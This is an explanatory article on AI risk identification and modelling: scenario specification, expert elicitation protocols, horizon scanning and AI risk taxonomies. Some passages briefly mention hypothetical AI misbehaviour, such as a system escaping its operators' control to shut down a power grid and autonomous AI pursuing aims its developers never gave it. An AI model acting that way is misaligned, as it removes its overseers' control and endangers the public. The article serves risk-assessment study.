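# How AI risks are identified and modelled before experts are asked for probabilities

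## What has to be settled before an expert can give a probability

Risk identification and risk modelling are the stages of risk assessment that come before anyone quantifies a risk. Identification means searching for things that could go wrong. Modelling sets out how each of them would happen, in enough detail for other people to criticise the account. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from people who know a field, follows. Nuclear engineers and decision analysts worked out versions of this order in the 1970s. Researchers have since begun to apply it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where experts now give probabilities for events as large as human extinction. Logic and evidence both bear on whether this preparation makes those probabilities more trustworthy, and the evidence is uneven.

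The question "How likely is an AI catastrophe from a cyberattack?" leaves out at least six things, including who or what carries out the attack, how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and over what period. Suppose one expert pictures a criminal gang that writes ransomware with a language model. She counts a loss of a billion dollars as a catastrophe, thinks about the next ten years, and answers 20%. Another pictures an AI system that escapes its operators' control and shuts down a power grid. He counts only events with many thousands of deaths, thinks about the next five years, and answers 0.1%. Their answers differ by a factor of 200, yet each might accept the other's number after learning what the other had assumed. If both had said 5%, their agreement would have been meaningless too, because they would have been estimating the probabilities of different events.

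| Element | Readings the vague question allows | One way of fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Criminals, a state, an AI system acting without instructions | A criminal group without state backing |
| First event | A theft of passwords, a new software flaw, a model that escapes control | The group uses an AI model to find an unknown flaw in grid-control software |
| Path | Almost anything | The group enters several operators' networks and cuts power to a large region |
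| Harm | Deaths, money, loss of public services | Direct economic losses |
| Threshold | From millions to trillions of dollars | $10 billion or more |
| Period | A year, a decade, a century | The five years from January 2027 |

With the last column filled in, the question is long and rather ugly, but events can now settle it. (Its wording may still push the number up or down, which is a separate problem.)

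### Hazard, harm and risk

Risk analysts have struggled to agree on a definition of "risk". In a talk published as *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), the risk analyst Stan Kaplan recounted that the Society for Risk Analysis appointed a committee to define the term. After four years, the committee gave up and advised authors to choose a definition and explain it. Standards still differ. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) cite three definitions in current use: the possibility that an undesired event will occur, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the combination of the probability of a harm with its severity. Safety engineers mostly use the third.

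A hazard is a source of possible harm, and harm is the damage that results. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with an ocean crossing. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. For AI, a model's ability to find unknown software flaws is a hazard, and the money lost after an attack is harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) criticizes most published risk estimates for AI for assessing only the hazard. Developers measure what a model can do, but a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate. It doesn't show who would use the capability, against which target, or how much damage would follow.

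Kaplan and Garrick's own definition begins from three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet, and risk is the set of such triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. Without the probabilities, the pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ) describe the hazard. The definition does not use the familiar formula "probability times consequence", because that formula gives the same result for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths as for one certain death, and few people would treat the two alike.

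The set of triplets yields a curve that shows the chance of at least a given amount of damage. To build it, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst. In an invented example, AI-enabled attacks over a five-year period have a 10% chance of costing $1 billion, a 2% chance of costing $10 billion and a 0.1% chance of costing $100 billion, and these outcomes are mutually exclusive. The chance of at least $100 billion in damage is then 0.1%, of at least $10 billion 2.1%, and of at least $1 billion 12.1%. Two experts who agreed on all these figures would still give probabilities of "catastrophe" more than a hundredfold apart if one defined it as at least $1 billion in damage and the other as at least $100 billion.

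Identification supplies the scenario, sᵢ, which is the first member of each triplet. The probability pᵢ and the consequence xᵢ both refer to that scenario, so neither has a meaning until it is specified. The list of scenarios will never be complete, so Kaplan and Garrick added a category, "other", for every scenario that nobody had thought of, and asked what probability to assign it.

The question also needs to specify whether the expert should give a frequency or a probability. Kaplan separates events that recur, for which the analyst can state a frequency, from one-off events such as a mission to Mars, for which a probability expresses degree of confidence. Where an event could recur but there is too little data to show how often, he puts a probability distribution over the unknown frequency. "How many such attacks per year?" and "Will there be one by 2031?" are therefore different questions,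 even with the same actor, path and harm.

Experts can still disagree once all this is settled. Kaplan and Garrick held that risk depends on what the observer knows, and gave the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in was safe. People who knew about the snake would have said it wasn't, and neither side would have misread the question. A good specification removes disagreements that come from experts talking about different events, and leaves those that come from differences in what they know, which evidence can reduce.

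"Scenario" has two meanings in this literature. In the triplet, it means a risk scenario, a specified sequence of events from a hazard to a harm, to which someone can give a probability. Strictly, a risk scenario is a class of sequences, since "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes. Planners more often mean an exploratory scenario, which describes one plausible future to help people consider more possibilities and notice risks, and usually has no probability. A reader who treats an exploratory scenario as a forecast, or an expert who gives it a probability, has probably confused the two meanings.

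### Finding, modelling and eliciting

Koessler and Schuett follow the international standard ISO 31000, which divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Evaluation means deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and it comes after experts have given probabilities. The work before evaluation consists of finding candidate problems, building a domain model and eliciting probabilities. A domain model is an explicit account of the factors in a risk and how they affect one another, built so that experts can criticise and quantify it. Fault trees and Bayesian networks are common forms.

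Identifying risks and estimating their probabilities are separate tasks, and a team can do one well and the other badly. A panel with an excellent forecasting record will not estimate a danger that nobody listed, and a careful causal diagram can still be followed by careless estimates. Touzet and colleagues find that most existing work on AI separates scenario building from estimation. Researchers tend to quantify the steps that already have a measurement, rather than those that matter most in causing harm.

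Decision analysts made preparation an explicit part of asking experts for probabilities. In the early 1970s the Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) interviewed experts for companies and government agencies and turned their judgement into probability distributions, a process it called "encoding". *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975), the best-known account of the method, stresses the balance between modelling a quantity further and asking an expert about it. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) divides the interview into five stages: motivating, structuring, conditioning, encoding and verifying. The main questioning about probabilities begins only at the fourth stage. During conditioning, the interviewer brings out the information behind the expert's judgement and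 tries to counter anchors, which are starting figures that pull later answers towards them.

The manual also contains a test for whether a quantity is ready. A clairvoyant who knows the future, but will not guess what the questioner means, should be able to give its value without asking for clarification. If the question were "the price of wheat in 1980", the clairvoyant would have to ask what kind of wheat, how much of it, on which date, at which exchange, and whether the buyer's or the seller's price. The clairvoyant could answer with one number if asked for the closing price of 10,000 bushels on 30 June 1980 at the Chicago exchange. The vague cyberattack question fails this test because it leaves at least six things to clarify.

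Structuring also makes experts' unstated conditions explicit. Someone who forecasts the sales of a new product may be thinking about whether the main competitor will launch a similar one. The manual advises asking for a separate probability for each case, because people combine uncertain quantities badly. But conditioning one variable on another increases the number of distributions needed. Three independent variables with three possible outcomes each need three probability distributions, but if each depends on the ones before it, they need thirteen (1 + 3 + 9). The manual therefore advises looking, before the interviews start, for a structure in which the variables are independent.

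Early practitioners spent most of their time on this work. Ronald Howard, a founder of the field, allotted about 60% of the effort to defining the variables and their relations, 25% to the probabilistic phase and the rest to working out the value of further information, in a 1968 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). The case for these practices rested mainly on consulting experience. Staël von Holstein and Matheson acknowledge that laboratory studies had not addressed the main problems they met in interviews. The clairvoyant test hardly needs experimental support, because no answer can be accurate if the question has no definite answer. Whether a more detailed structure makes an expert's probability more accurate is an empirical question that experience alone does not settle.

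Nuclear engineers arrived at a similar order of steps for a different reason. Severe reactor accidents were too rare to count, so analysts had to construct accident scenarios. In the procedure Kaplan describes, they write down the "as planned" scenario in which everything works, look for initiating events that would knock the system off that course, and follow the branches from each event to an end state. The Reactor Safety Study, the American government's analysis of nuclear power plants in the 1970s, made the resulting risk curves famous. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), Roger Cooke, who developed a widely used method for combining experts' judgements, calls the nuclear work of the 1990s the most influential in working out how to elicit dependence between uncertain quantities.

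### How a Delphi study and the IDEA protocol work

In a Delphi study, a facilitator sends the same questions to a panel of experts, who answer separately and anonymously. The facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and each expert keeps or revises their original answer. This repeats until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is complete. Anonymity is meant to stop the most senior or most talkative member from swaying the group. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the technique to companies trying to build human-level AI, partly because it combines different viewpoints and can be done remotely. However, experts who exchange only written summaries are slow to discover that they have read a question differently.

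The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi procedure that leaves room for that discovery. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues set it out for ecologists and conservation managers in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, and Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) gives a shorter version. It runs as follows:

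1. The organisers recruit a diverse group and prepare questions that have a probability or a quantity as their answer.
2. The experts investigate the questions and clarify what they mean. Each then privately gives a first estimate with an interval around it.
3. The facilitator shows the experts how their estimates compare with those of the others.
4. The experts discuss the differences, their evidence and their readings of the question.
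5. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
6. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, so nobody has to give way for the sake of a consensus.

An expert's private estimate of a quantity has four parts. Suppose the question is how many days a region would go without power after a given attack. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally a percentage for how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. The limits come first so that the expert does not set them too close to the best guess. For a yes-or-no event, the expert gives only a lower limit, an upper limit and a best estimate of the probability.

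An experiment by E. C. Capen shows why experts should be asked separately how confident they are in a range. He asked more than 1,200 members of a petroleum engineers' society to give ranges for the answers to ten factual questions, such as the length of the Amazon. Some groups had to give ranges they were 98% sure of, others 90%, and so on down to 30%. His 1976 paper reports that the members missed about 68% of the answers whichever level he asked for, though with 98% ranges they should have missed only 2%. Capen concluded that people give much the same range regardless of the instruction, and advised them to write the range down first and then attach a modest probability to it. The four-part question follows a similar order, except that the expert supplies the probability. That figure may also be too high. In a true-or-false test that Capen describes, people who claimed to be 90% sure were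 right about 65% of the time.

### Why AI depends on this preparation

Organisers turn to expert elicitation when data are "absent or uninformative" (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2022, *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*). A motor insurer can take both the accident scenarios and their frequencies from past claims. For advanced AI, Touzet and colleagues point to a lack of historical data. They add that outside researchers often have no access to the models, and that developers have no complete blueprint of a system's internal logic, because it comes from training rather than design. Behaviour in a laboratory test is also an uncertain guide to behaviour elsewhere. Organisers therefore have to develop more of the scenario list through deliberate search and reasoning, and any error they make at this stage affects every later estimate.

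The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, discusses the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report. Measures taken early may prove unnecessary or useless, but waiting for clear evidence may leave it too late to act. The ways it lists to address this dilemma include horizon scanning, scenario analysis, threat modelling, probabilistic risk assessment, the Delphi method and event trees. Nuclear safety, cybersecurity and flight control use such techniques, but they are "not yet widely used in AI risk assessment".

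That sentence is a judgement by specialists, with citations, and isn't based on a count of companies. It dates from 2025, and practice may have changed since. In December of that year, Touzet and colleagues similarly described the modelling of AI risks as still in its infancy. By then, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already called on its signatories to model systemic risks.

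## Horizon scanning for problems not yet on any list

In his 2006 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. William Sutherland, a zoologist at Cambridge, thought his colleagues could have foreseen the problem if they had looked for it. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019) gives this failure as the reason for the first horizon scan of global conservation, in 2009.

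Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of problems that are not yet widely recognised. The definition in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* also includes opportunities, and limits the search to the medium and long term. Scanners call each candidate an "issue". An issue may be a hazard, a new technology, a change in the law or a shift in who pays for research, so a finished scan is not yet a list of risk scenarios.

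Several related activities have similar names, and fraud with cloned voices shows how they differ. A trend analyst would extrapolate from the number of cases per month, which requires a history of cases. In environmental scanning, as the term is usually understood, a bank would follow its competitors and suppliers to decide what to buy this year (some writers also use the term for horizon scanning). Someone doing incident monitoring would log each fraud after it happened. A horizon scanner would have looked for the problem before the first fraud, when there were no cases to count. Futurists also call horizon scanning of this kind emerging issues analysis.

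The boundaries of horizon scanning are loose in practice, and *Aligning Horizon Scanning Approaches with Differing Needs and Topics* treats it as an umbrella term for many approaches. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) make a more useful division in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, a chapter first published in 2020. They distinguish exploratory scanning, in which people look for issues that nobody has listed, from issue-centred scanning, in which people look for further evidence that an issue they already have is, or isn't, emerging.

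### Weak signals

Horizon scanners look for "weak signals", early pieces of evidence that are too limited to establish anything on their own. A weak signal might be a scientific paper describing a new technique, or a social media post about a Tasmanian devil with a tumour on its face.

A report of a distant problem can become a warning once analysts find how the problem could spread. The International Biosecurity Intelligence System (IBIS) is a web application that collects news, research and social media posts about animal and plant disease, which registered users then filter. It picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from a French farm with the disease. Further searching showed that businesses closed by the virus were selling their equipment abroad, so the virus could reach Australia the same way. The Australian government responded by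 requiring the decontamination of all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

A weak signal is hard to tell from an irrelevant one when it first appears, because the difference is whether it turns out to be the first evidence of something important. A sick Tasmanian devil might be an early case in an epidemic or an isolated one. People later remember the reports that proved important and forget the many that didn't, so the signals seem clearer than they did at the time.

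Organisers measure an issue's novelty by asking how many people on an expert panel have already heard of it. The most recent conservation scan, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues' *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, treated an issue as too well known if more than 55% of participants had heard of it. Most obscure issues stay obscure because they are unimportant, so the panel has to judge importance separately, and no comparable measure exists for that.

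### How an expert scan works

The organisers first decide what field to search, how far ahead to look and who will use the results. If they define the field too broadly, participants won't know what to look for. Staff on a United States Forest Service project began with "natural resources and the environment", found in a trial that this was unmanageable, and narrowed it to forests.

They then recruit a panel, usually of 25 to 40 people. The choice of panel largely determines what the scan can find, because nobody can submit an issue from a field they never encounter. The 27 participants in the first biological engineering scan, *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017), all came from Britain and the United States. Its successor, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020), recruited 38 people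 from six continents. About half were new and 39% came from the humanities and social sciences, but industry, policy-makers and communities were still under-represented.

Each participant submits two to five issues, from their own reading or from colleagues. The 26 participants in the 2026 conservation scan consulted an estimated 700 people. Issues have to be similar in breadth, because a broad one such as "regulation of bioengineering" contains many narrow ones and tends to score higher than any of them, but gives a decision-maker little information. To show participants how broad an issue should be, the organisers of the 2017 scan circulated one example at five levels of detail. The broadest level was all research that can be used for both benefit and harm, and the narrowest was a single symposium on experiments that give microbes new abilities. Participants had to aim for the middle level,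 which was the changing regulation of such experiments. That is specific enough to discuss, although it would still fail the clairvoyant test.

The organisers merge duplicates, remove the names and send the list to everyone. Each participant privately scores every issue from 1 to 1,000 for suitability, a combination of novelty, plausibility and potential impact. They also note whether they had heard of the issue. (In the conservation scan for 2026, the criteria were novelty and impact.) Participants tire as they work through 80 or 90 issues, so Sutherland's team sent out the list in three different orders.

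People use such a scale differently. In the biological engineering scans, the organisers therefore converted each score x into a standardised score:

z = (x − m) / s

Here m is the average of the participant's scores, and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. Suppose two people both average 500, but the first has a standard deviation of 50 and the second has one of 200. A score of 600 is unusually high for the first person (z = 2) but not for the second (z = 0.5). The organisers average the standardised scores and keep roughly the top half of the list.

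Before the workshop, each remaining issue goes to two or three people who did not propose it and usually aren't experts in it. They look for evidence for and against it. At the workshop for the 2020 scan, participants discussed each issue for about ten minutes, and its proposer had to stay silent until at least three others had spoken. Everyone then scored the issue again in private. The procedure is a form of the Delphi method. Kemp's team describe theirs as an application of the IDEA protocol to issues instead of quantities.

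| Scan | Participants | Long list | Short list | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological engineering, 2017 | 27 | 70 | 34 | 20 |
| Bioengineering, 2020 | 38 (25 at the workshop) | 83 | 41 | 20 |
| Conservation, for 2026 | 26 | 96 submitted, 88 scored | 35 | 15 |

Other years of the conservation series look much the same. A panel of 25 cut 97 topics to 15 in *A 2021 Horizon Scan of Emerging Global Biological Conservation Issues* (Sutherland, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020). Three years later, a panel of 31 cut 96 issues to 15, according to *Horizon scan identifies 15 most pressing issues for conservation* (2023). The length of the final list depends partly on how much a busy reader will look at, so the issue ranked sixteenth may matter nearly as much as the one ranked fifteenth.

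Discussion changes the outcome a good deal. Of the final 20 issues in the 2020 scan, 11 had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round, including four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation shifted people's views. It probably did, but 13 of the 38 original scorers did not attend the workshop, so some of the change may have come from the different panel. The change also doesn't show that the rankings improved, because participants may have been swayed by a persuasive speaker rather than by learning something.

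The 2017 and 2020 lists also differ substantially, though the organisers used nearly the same procedure. Kemp's team suggest that the differences come from a wider definition of the field, new participants and three years of research. Nobody has separated these effects. To do so, organisers would have to give two panels the same brief in the same year and compare their lists. Until someone does this, readers can't tell how much a list depends on who was invited rather than on the field itself.

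### How well the scans have done

*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence on accuracy. It followed up all 15 topics from the first conservation scan, in 2009. Five appeared to have had widespread prominence and effects, among them microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to collect environmental data. Six had had moderate effects, one had had low effects, and three had not emerged.

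To judge this, the reviewers wrote a short review of each topic, counted the scientific and news articles that mentioned it before and after 2009, and had a panel score how much its importance had changed in a Delphi-style exercise. They also used surveys of conservation organisations in 2010 and 2018. In the 2010 survey, 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastics as an issue and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat, so the 2009 panel had found some issues that many specialists didn't yet know about.

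The review's figures show that 5 of the 15 issues had become important, or 11 if moderate effects count. Sutherland and Ockendon wrote that "almost all" had grown in importance, which is a generous reading of those figures. Sutherland led both the scan and the review, and article counts measure attention, which may rise because a scan publicised the topic. The larger problem is the lack of a comparison. A fairer test would also follow the issues that the panel rejected in 2009. If a third of those had become important too, the scoring and discussion would have added nothing to the original submissions.

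Such a review also can't show what the scan missed. It starts from the final list, so an issue that nobody submitted never comes up. Suppose five other conservation issues became as important as microplastics over those ten years. The panel would have found half of the ten. If there were 45 others, it would have found a tenth. The review would report five successes out of 15 in either case. For someone compiling a list of catastrophic risks, the proportion found matters more than the proportion of listed items that came true, because a false alarm costs a few hours of an expert's time and a missed catastrophe may get no probability at all. In their chapter, Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that research on missed issues is still needed. (Methods for estimating how many risks remain unfound come later.)

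Other evidence for the method has the same weakness. Kemp and colleagues mention that the 2017 panel had listed platform technologies for responding to pandemics, and that developers later built many COVID-19 vaccine candidates on existing platforms. They also cite a long-running Delphi study of the health sector that got 14 of 18 developments right, and add that the IDEA protocol has done well against prediction markets. That last finding is about forecasts on existing questions, while a horizon scan has to come up with the questions.

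A sound warning can look like a false alarm if the problem is then prevented. In 2016 Sutherland's panel warned of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the ice retreated. An international agreement implemented in 2021 prevents such fishing for at least 16 years, so anyone who counted only the problems that materialised would mark the warning as wrong. Sutherland and colleagues say it isn't possible to determine whether listing an issue affects what becomes of it.

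Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) says horizon scanning is meant to improve "preparedness, rather than accuracy". That aim is reasonable and cheap to pursue. The conservation scan had an annual budget of £9,000 in 2019. But the claim that scans improve preparedness also needs evidence. Awareness of all 15 topics from 2009 rose among the organisations surveyed, yet awareness of microplastics would have risen without any scan. When the chapter by Wintle's team first appeared in 2020, nobody had tested how effectively scans inform policy, research or spending.

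### AI as a subject and as a tool

Horizon scans in neighbouring fields have included AI. The 2020 bioengineering panel listed the design of proteins for a chosen function, which machine learning was making easier. It warned that the same methods could produce biological agents more lethal or more specific than existing ones, and expected the issue to matter within five years. The conservation panel that met in September 2025 chose three AI topics for its final 15: small models that run on cheap sensors without an internet connection, chips that compute with light, and computer simulations of real places or systems. It considered benefits for wildlife monitoring as well as demands on energy and land. These topics are useful prompts for ecologists, but an AI specialist would learn little from them about catastrophic risk. Sutherland and Ockendon admit that they have struggled to find people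 with a broad grasp of new technologies.

The conservation series also includes an attempt to assess one of its AI predictions. In 2016 the panel listed "artificial superintelligence". Ten years later, Sutherland and colleagues highlight its "rapid development", citing AI systems that identify species and process images and sound recordings. These systems are important to conservationists, but they are not superintelligence. The 2016 label was so vague that almost any progress in AI could count in its favour. If the panel had said what a system would have to do, and by when, a later reader could have decided whether the prediction had come true.

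None of these panels attached probabilities to its final list. To avoid a false sense of precision, Kemp's team grouped its issues by when they were likely to become relevant instead of ranking them. A suitability score can't be read as a probability, because an issue may score 300 if participants think it unlikely, have all heard of it, or expect it to do little harm. Before experts can be asked for the probability of "malicious use of advanced neurochemistry", another item from 2020, somebody has to turn it into a particular actor doing a particular thing.

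IBIS comes closer to combining the two jobs. Its users can open a page for an emerging issue, gather reports on it, and make forecasts in a section based on the Delphi method. In their chapter, Wintle and colleagues argue that policy-makers gain most when scanning is combined with contextual analysis and forecasting. They suggest that combining air traffic data with disease surveillance might have helped people anticipate the arrival of West Nile virus in the United States in 1999.

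Software can also do some of the reading. When the chapter appeared, automated scanning mostly meant searching for keywords and sorting the results with machine learning. It was fast and could cover far more text than a panel, but it could only find material that was already online, it missed much that was behind paywalls or on private networks, and it needed the right keywords, which requires some idea of what to look for. A language model may ease the keyword problem, since it can work from a description such as "reports of AI systems doing things their operators did not expect". But it can't read a laboratory's unpublished results, where the earliest signs of problems with advanced AI may well appear.

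During preparations for the 2026 conservation scan, the organisers discovered that two of the submitted issues had been written with generative AI. They kept both but examined them more strictly than the rest, and neither reached the final 15. This is very weak evidence about whether language models can find good issues, because the two faced extra scrutiny and most human submissions failed too. A better test would mix more AI-written issues with human ones and hide their origin until scoring was over.

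### A severe problem that sounds implausible

A scoring panel is most likely to discard the rare, severe and strange problems that the people most concerned with catastrophe want to find. Suppose 25 participants score an unfamiliar way in which an AI system could cause mass deaths. Five of them understand the mechanism and give it 950 out of 1,000. The other 20 find it far-fetched and give it 200. The mean is 350, so the problem ranks below a more ordinary one that everyone scores at 400.

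Using the median, the middle score, makes this problem worse. In this example it is 200, and it would still be 200 if the number of supporters rose from five to twelve. The organisers of the conservation scans adopted medians to reduce bias, and a median does stop a few enthusiasts from pushing a favourite topic up the list. But it also stops a few well-informed people from doing so, and the scores alone are not enough to tell the two groups apart.

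The simplest remedy is to let participants rescue an issue before the first cut. In the 2017 scan, they rescued two issues and added another later. The rules for the 2026 scan let them propose keeping a low-ranked or well-known issue that they considered significant enough, and one survived as a result. Participants discuss a rescued issue at the workshop, where its supporters can explain the mechanism, and then vote on it along with the others.

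Kemp's team went further and appointed devil's advocates. They secretly asked two participants to submit more speculative and transformative issues, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. The first pair proposed nine issues, of which six reached the short list and four the final 20. Kemp and colleagues call this disproportionately successful, which is true per person, but the advantage per issue is smaller. About half of all issues reached the short list and about a quarter the final list, so four or five of nine ordinary issues would have reached the short list and two the final list. With so few issues, the difference could be luck. The advocates' issues were also hardly more obscure than the others, since 68% of participants had heard of them, against an average of 70% for all issues. The trial shows that the role is workable, but it remains unclear whether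 it brings in problems that a panel would otherwise dismiss.

Organisers could also score plausibility and impact separately. Kemp's team rejected this because it would burden participants for little benefit and make comparison with 2017 harder. Separate scores seem more useful when the results will go to risk modellers, because the organisers could pick out every issue that the panel thought improbable but devastating and pass it on whatever its total score. They could also reserve a few places on the final list for these issues, which futurists call "wild cards". The chapter by Wintle's team allows for flagging wild cards even when the evidence is limited.

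Organisers can also keep a rejected issue under review. *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* describes a process in which conservation organisations rated the impact and urgency of scanned issues. Each organisation also named triggers, which are developments that would make it reconsider its rating. For the unfamiliar AI problem, the 20 sceptics could agree to a trigger without changing their minds, such as the first laboratory demonstration of one step in the mechanism.

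Strange issues sometimes get through the ordinary vote. The final list for 2026 includes mirror life, hypothetical cells built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in living things. Such cells might evade immune systems and existing antimicrobial drugs, though nobody knows whether anyone can make them. But scientists had already issued urgent calls to prevent the danger before the panel met, so its members didn't have to rely on one colleague's word, as they would for a problem that only one participant had thought of.

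## Risk taxonomies and what happens when experts rate categories

A risk taxonomy sorts risks from existing lists into categories, whereas horizon scanning looks for risks that aren't on any list. Researchers can then ask experts how likely each category is to lead to disaster. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asking 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk. The panel gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Interpreting these figures requires knowing which risks each category includes.

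Taxonomies are easy to confuse with checklists and incident databases. Suppose a language model invents a court case and a lawyer cites it. A taxonomy would put the problem under a heading such as "false or misleading information". A checklist would tell the law firm to take steps such as looking up every citation before filing. An incident database would record the particular lawyer, court and date, but it would have no entry for a kind of disaster that has not yet happened or nearly happened.

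In practice, people mix the three. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, labels its incidents with categories from a taxonomy made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, calls the same project a "comprehensive checklist" in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*.

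### Building the MIT AI Risk Repository

By 2024 many researchers had published classifications of AI risk, and these conflicted with one another, even over the meaning of words such as "privacy". Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to combine them in *The AI Risk Repository*. They searched academic databases, using rules fixed in advance to decide which documents to include. They then asked the people who wrote those documents to suggest others, and followed citations back through the bibliographies and forward to later papers. They copied the risks in each document into a database, with quotations and page numbers.

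Slattery's team sorted the entries using a method called best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers choose the existing classification that best suits their material and try to place every risk in it. When a risk doesn't fit, they redefine a category, add a new one or change the structure, and continue until every risk fits. The team recorded each risk as its source presented it, without interpreting it, so vague sources produced vague entries. In the April 2025 version, 31% of risks had no clear indication of whether anyone intended the outcome.

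A single scheme didn't work. Some documents had categories such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake", which describes how a risk arises, and others had categories such as "noisy training data", which describes a particular defect. The team made two taxonomies instead. The causal taxonomy covers three things:

- whether a human or an AI system causes the risk;
- whether the outcome is intentional;
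- whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each also has an "other" option for unclear cases. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human–computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves. The April 2025 version divides these into 24 subdomains. A user can combine the two taxonomies, for instance to find every entry on unintended discrimination.

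Slattery and colleagues' repository grew from 777 risks from 43 documents in August 2024 to 1,612 risks from 65 documents in April 2025. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the December 2025 version added nine documents and took the total past 1,700. The journal article, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), *The AI risk repository*, gives 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

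These totals all count some dangers more than once, because the database adds a new entry each time another document lists the same danger. About 100 of the 1,612 entries in April 2025, for example, concerned unfair discrimination. Some authors also divide the subject more finely than others. The first 43 documents supplied an average of 18 risks each, and the next 22 supplied an average of 38.

The percentages are just as sensitive to the choice of documents. ITPro reported that in the first version, 51% of risks had an AI system as their cause and 34% had a human. By April 2025, eight months later, the team had added 22 documents, which changed the figures to 41% and 39%. The percentages reflect what writers on AI risk discuss, which may have little to do with how severe each risk is. "Competitive dynamics", the danger that developers or states racing one another will release unsafe systems,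 made up only 1% of entries in April 2025, but the experts in the Delphi study later rated it the most severe of the 24 categories, tied with two others.

The repository is still more complete than any of its sources. In April 2025, the average source covered 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 19.

### Dimensions instead of categories, and a much shorter list

Another approach is to describe each risk by several properties at once, as a doctor might record a patient's age, weight and blood pressure instead of choosing one label. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, proposes seven dimensions:

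| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional |
| Competency | The model succeeds at something people don't want, or fails at something they do |
| Entity | Humans, AI, or both together |
| Polarity | One AI agent, or several interacting |
| Linearity | A direct path to harm, or one with feedback loops and cascading failures |
| Reach | Harm stays with those directly involved, or spills over to others |
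| Order | A first effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect |

These values allow 192 combinations, which an analyst can search for risks that nobody has described. For example, the combination of unintentional, incompetent, multi-agent and non-linear might suggest thousands of mediocre purchasing agents whose small mistakes reinforce one another until a supply chain fails. A list of subjects would not prompt an analyst to think of this. Chin also attaches precautions to the values, so any intentional risk calls for checks on customers' identities, whatever the weapon.

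Chin applies the scheme to six catastrophic risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Here the hazard is a model with CBRN capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Separating these stages helps analysts turn a category into a risk scenario. The seven dimensions are harder to apply. Chin codes the reach of a CBRN attack as internalised, which the paper defines as having consequences that mostly stay with those directly involved, but the victims of a released pathogen clearly seem to be people who were not directly involved. If Chin, who designed the scheme, can produce a debatable entry like this one, two analysts working separately will probably produce many.

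Companies at the frontier of AI development work with far fewer categories. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the safety frameworks of the industry body's members, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It finds an emerging consensus on three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as an AI system pursuing aims that its developers never gave it. Every member's framework covers at least two of them. (The European Union's code of practice adds harmful manipulation.)

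The list is short because of its entry conditions. According to the Forum, these frameworks suit risks with four features:

1. The model adds to the danger, compared with existing tools such as search engines.
2. The harm could be very large, in the region of tens of billions of dollars or severe harm to many people.
3. There is a credible path to it, even if an unlikely one.
4. The damage could be immediate or irreversible.

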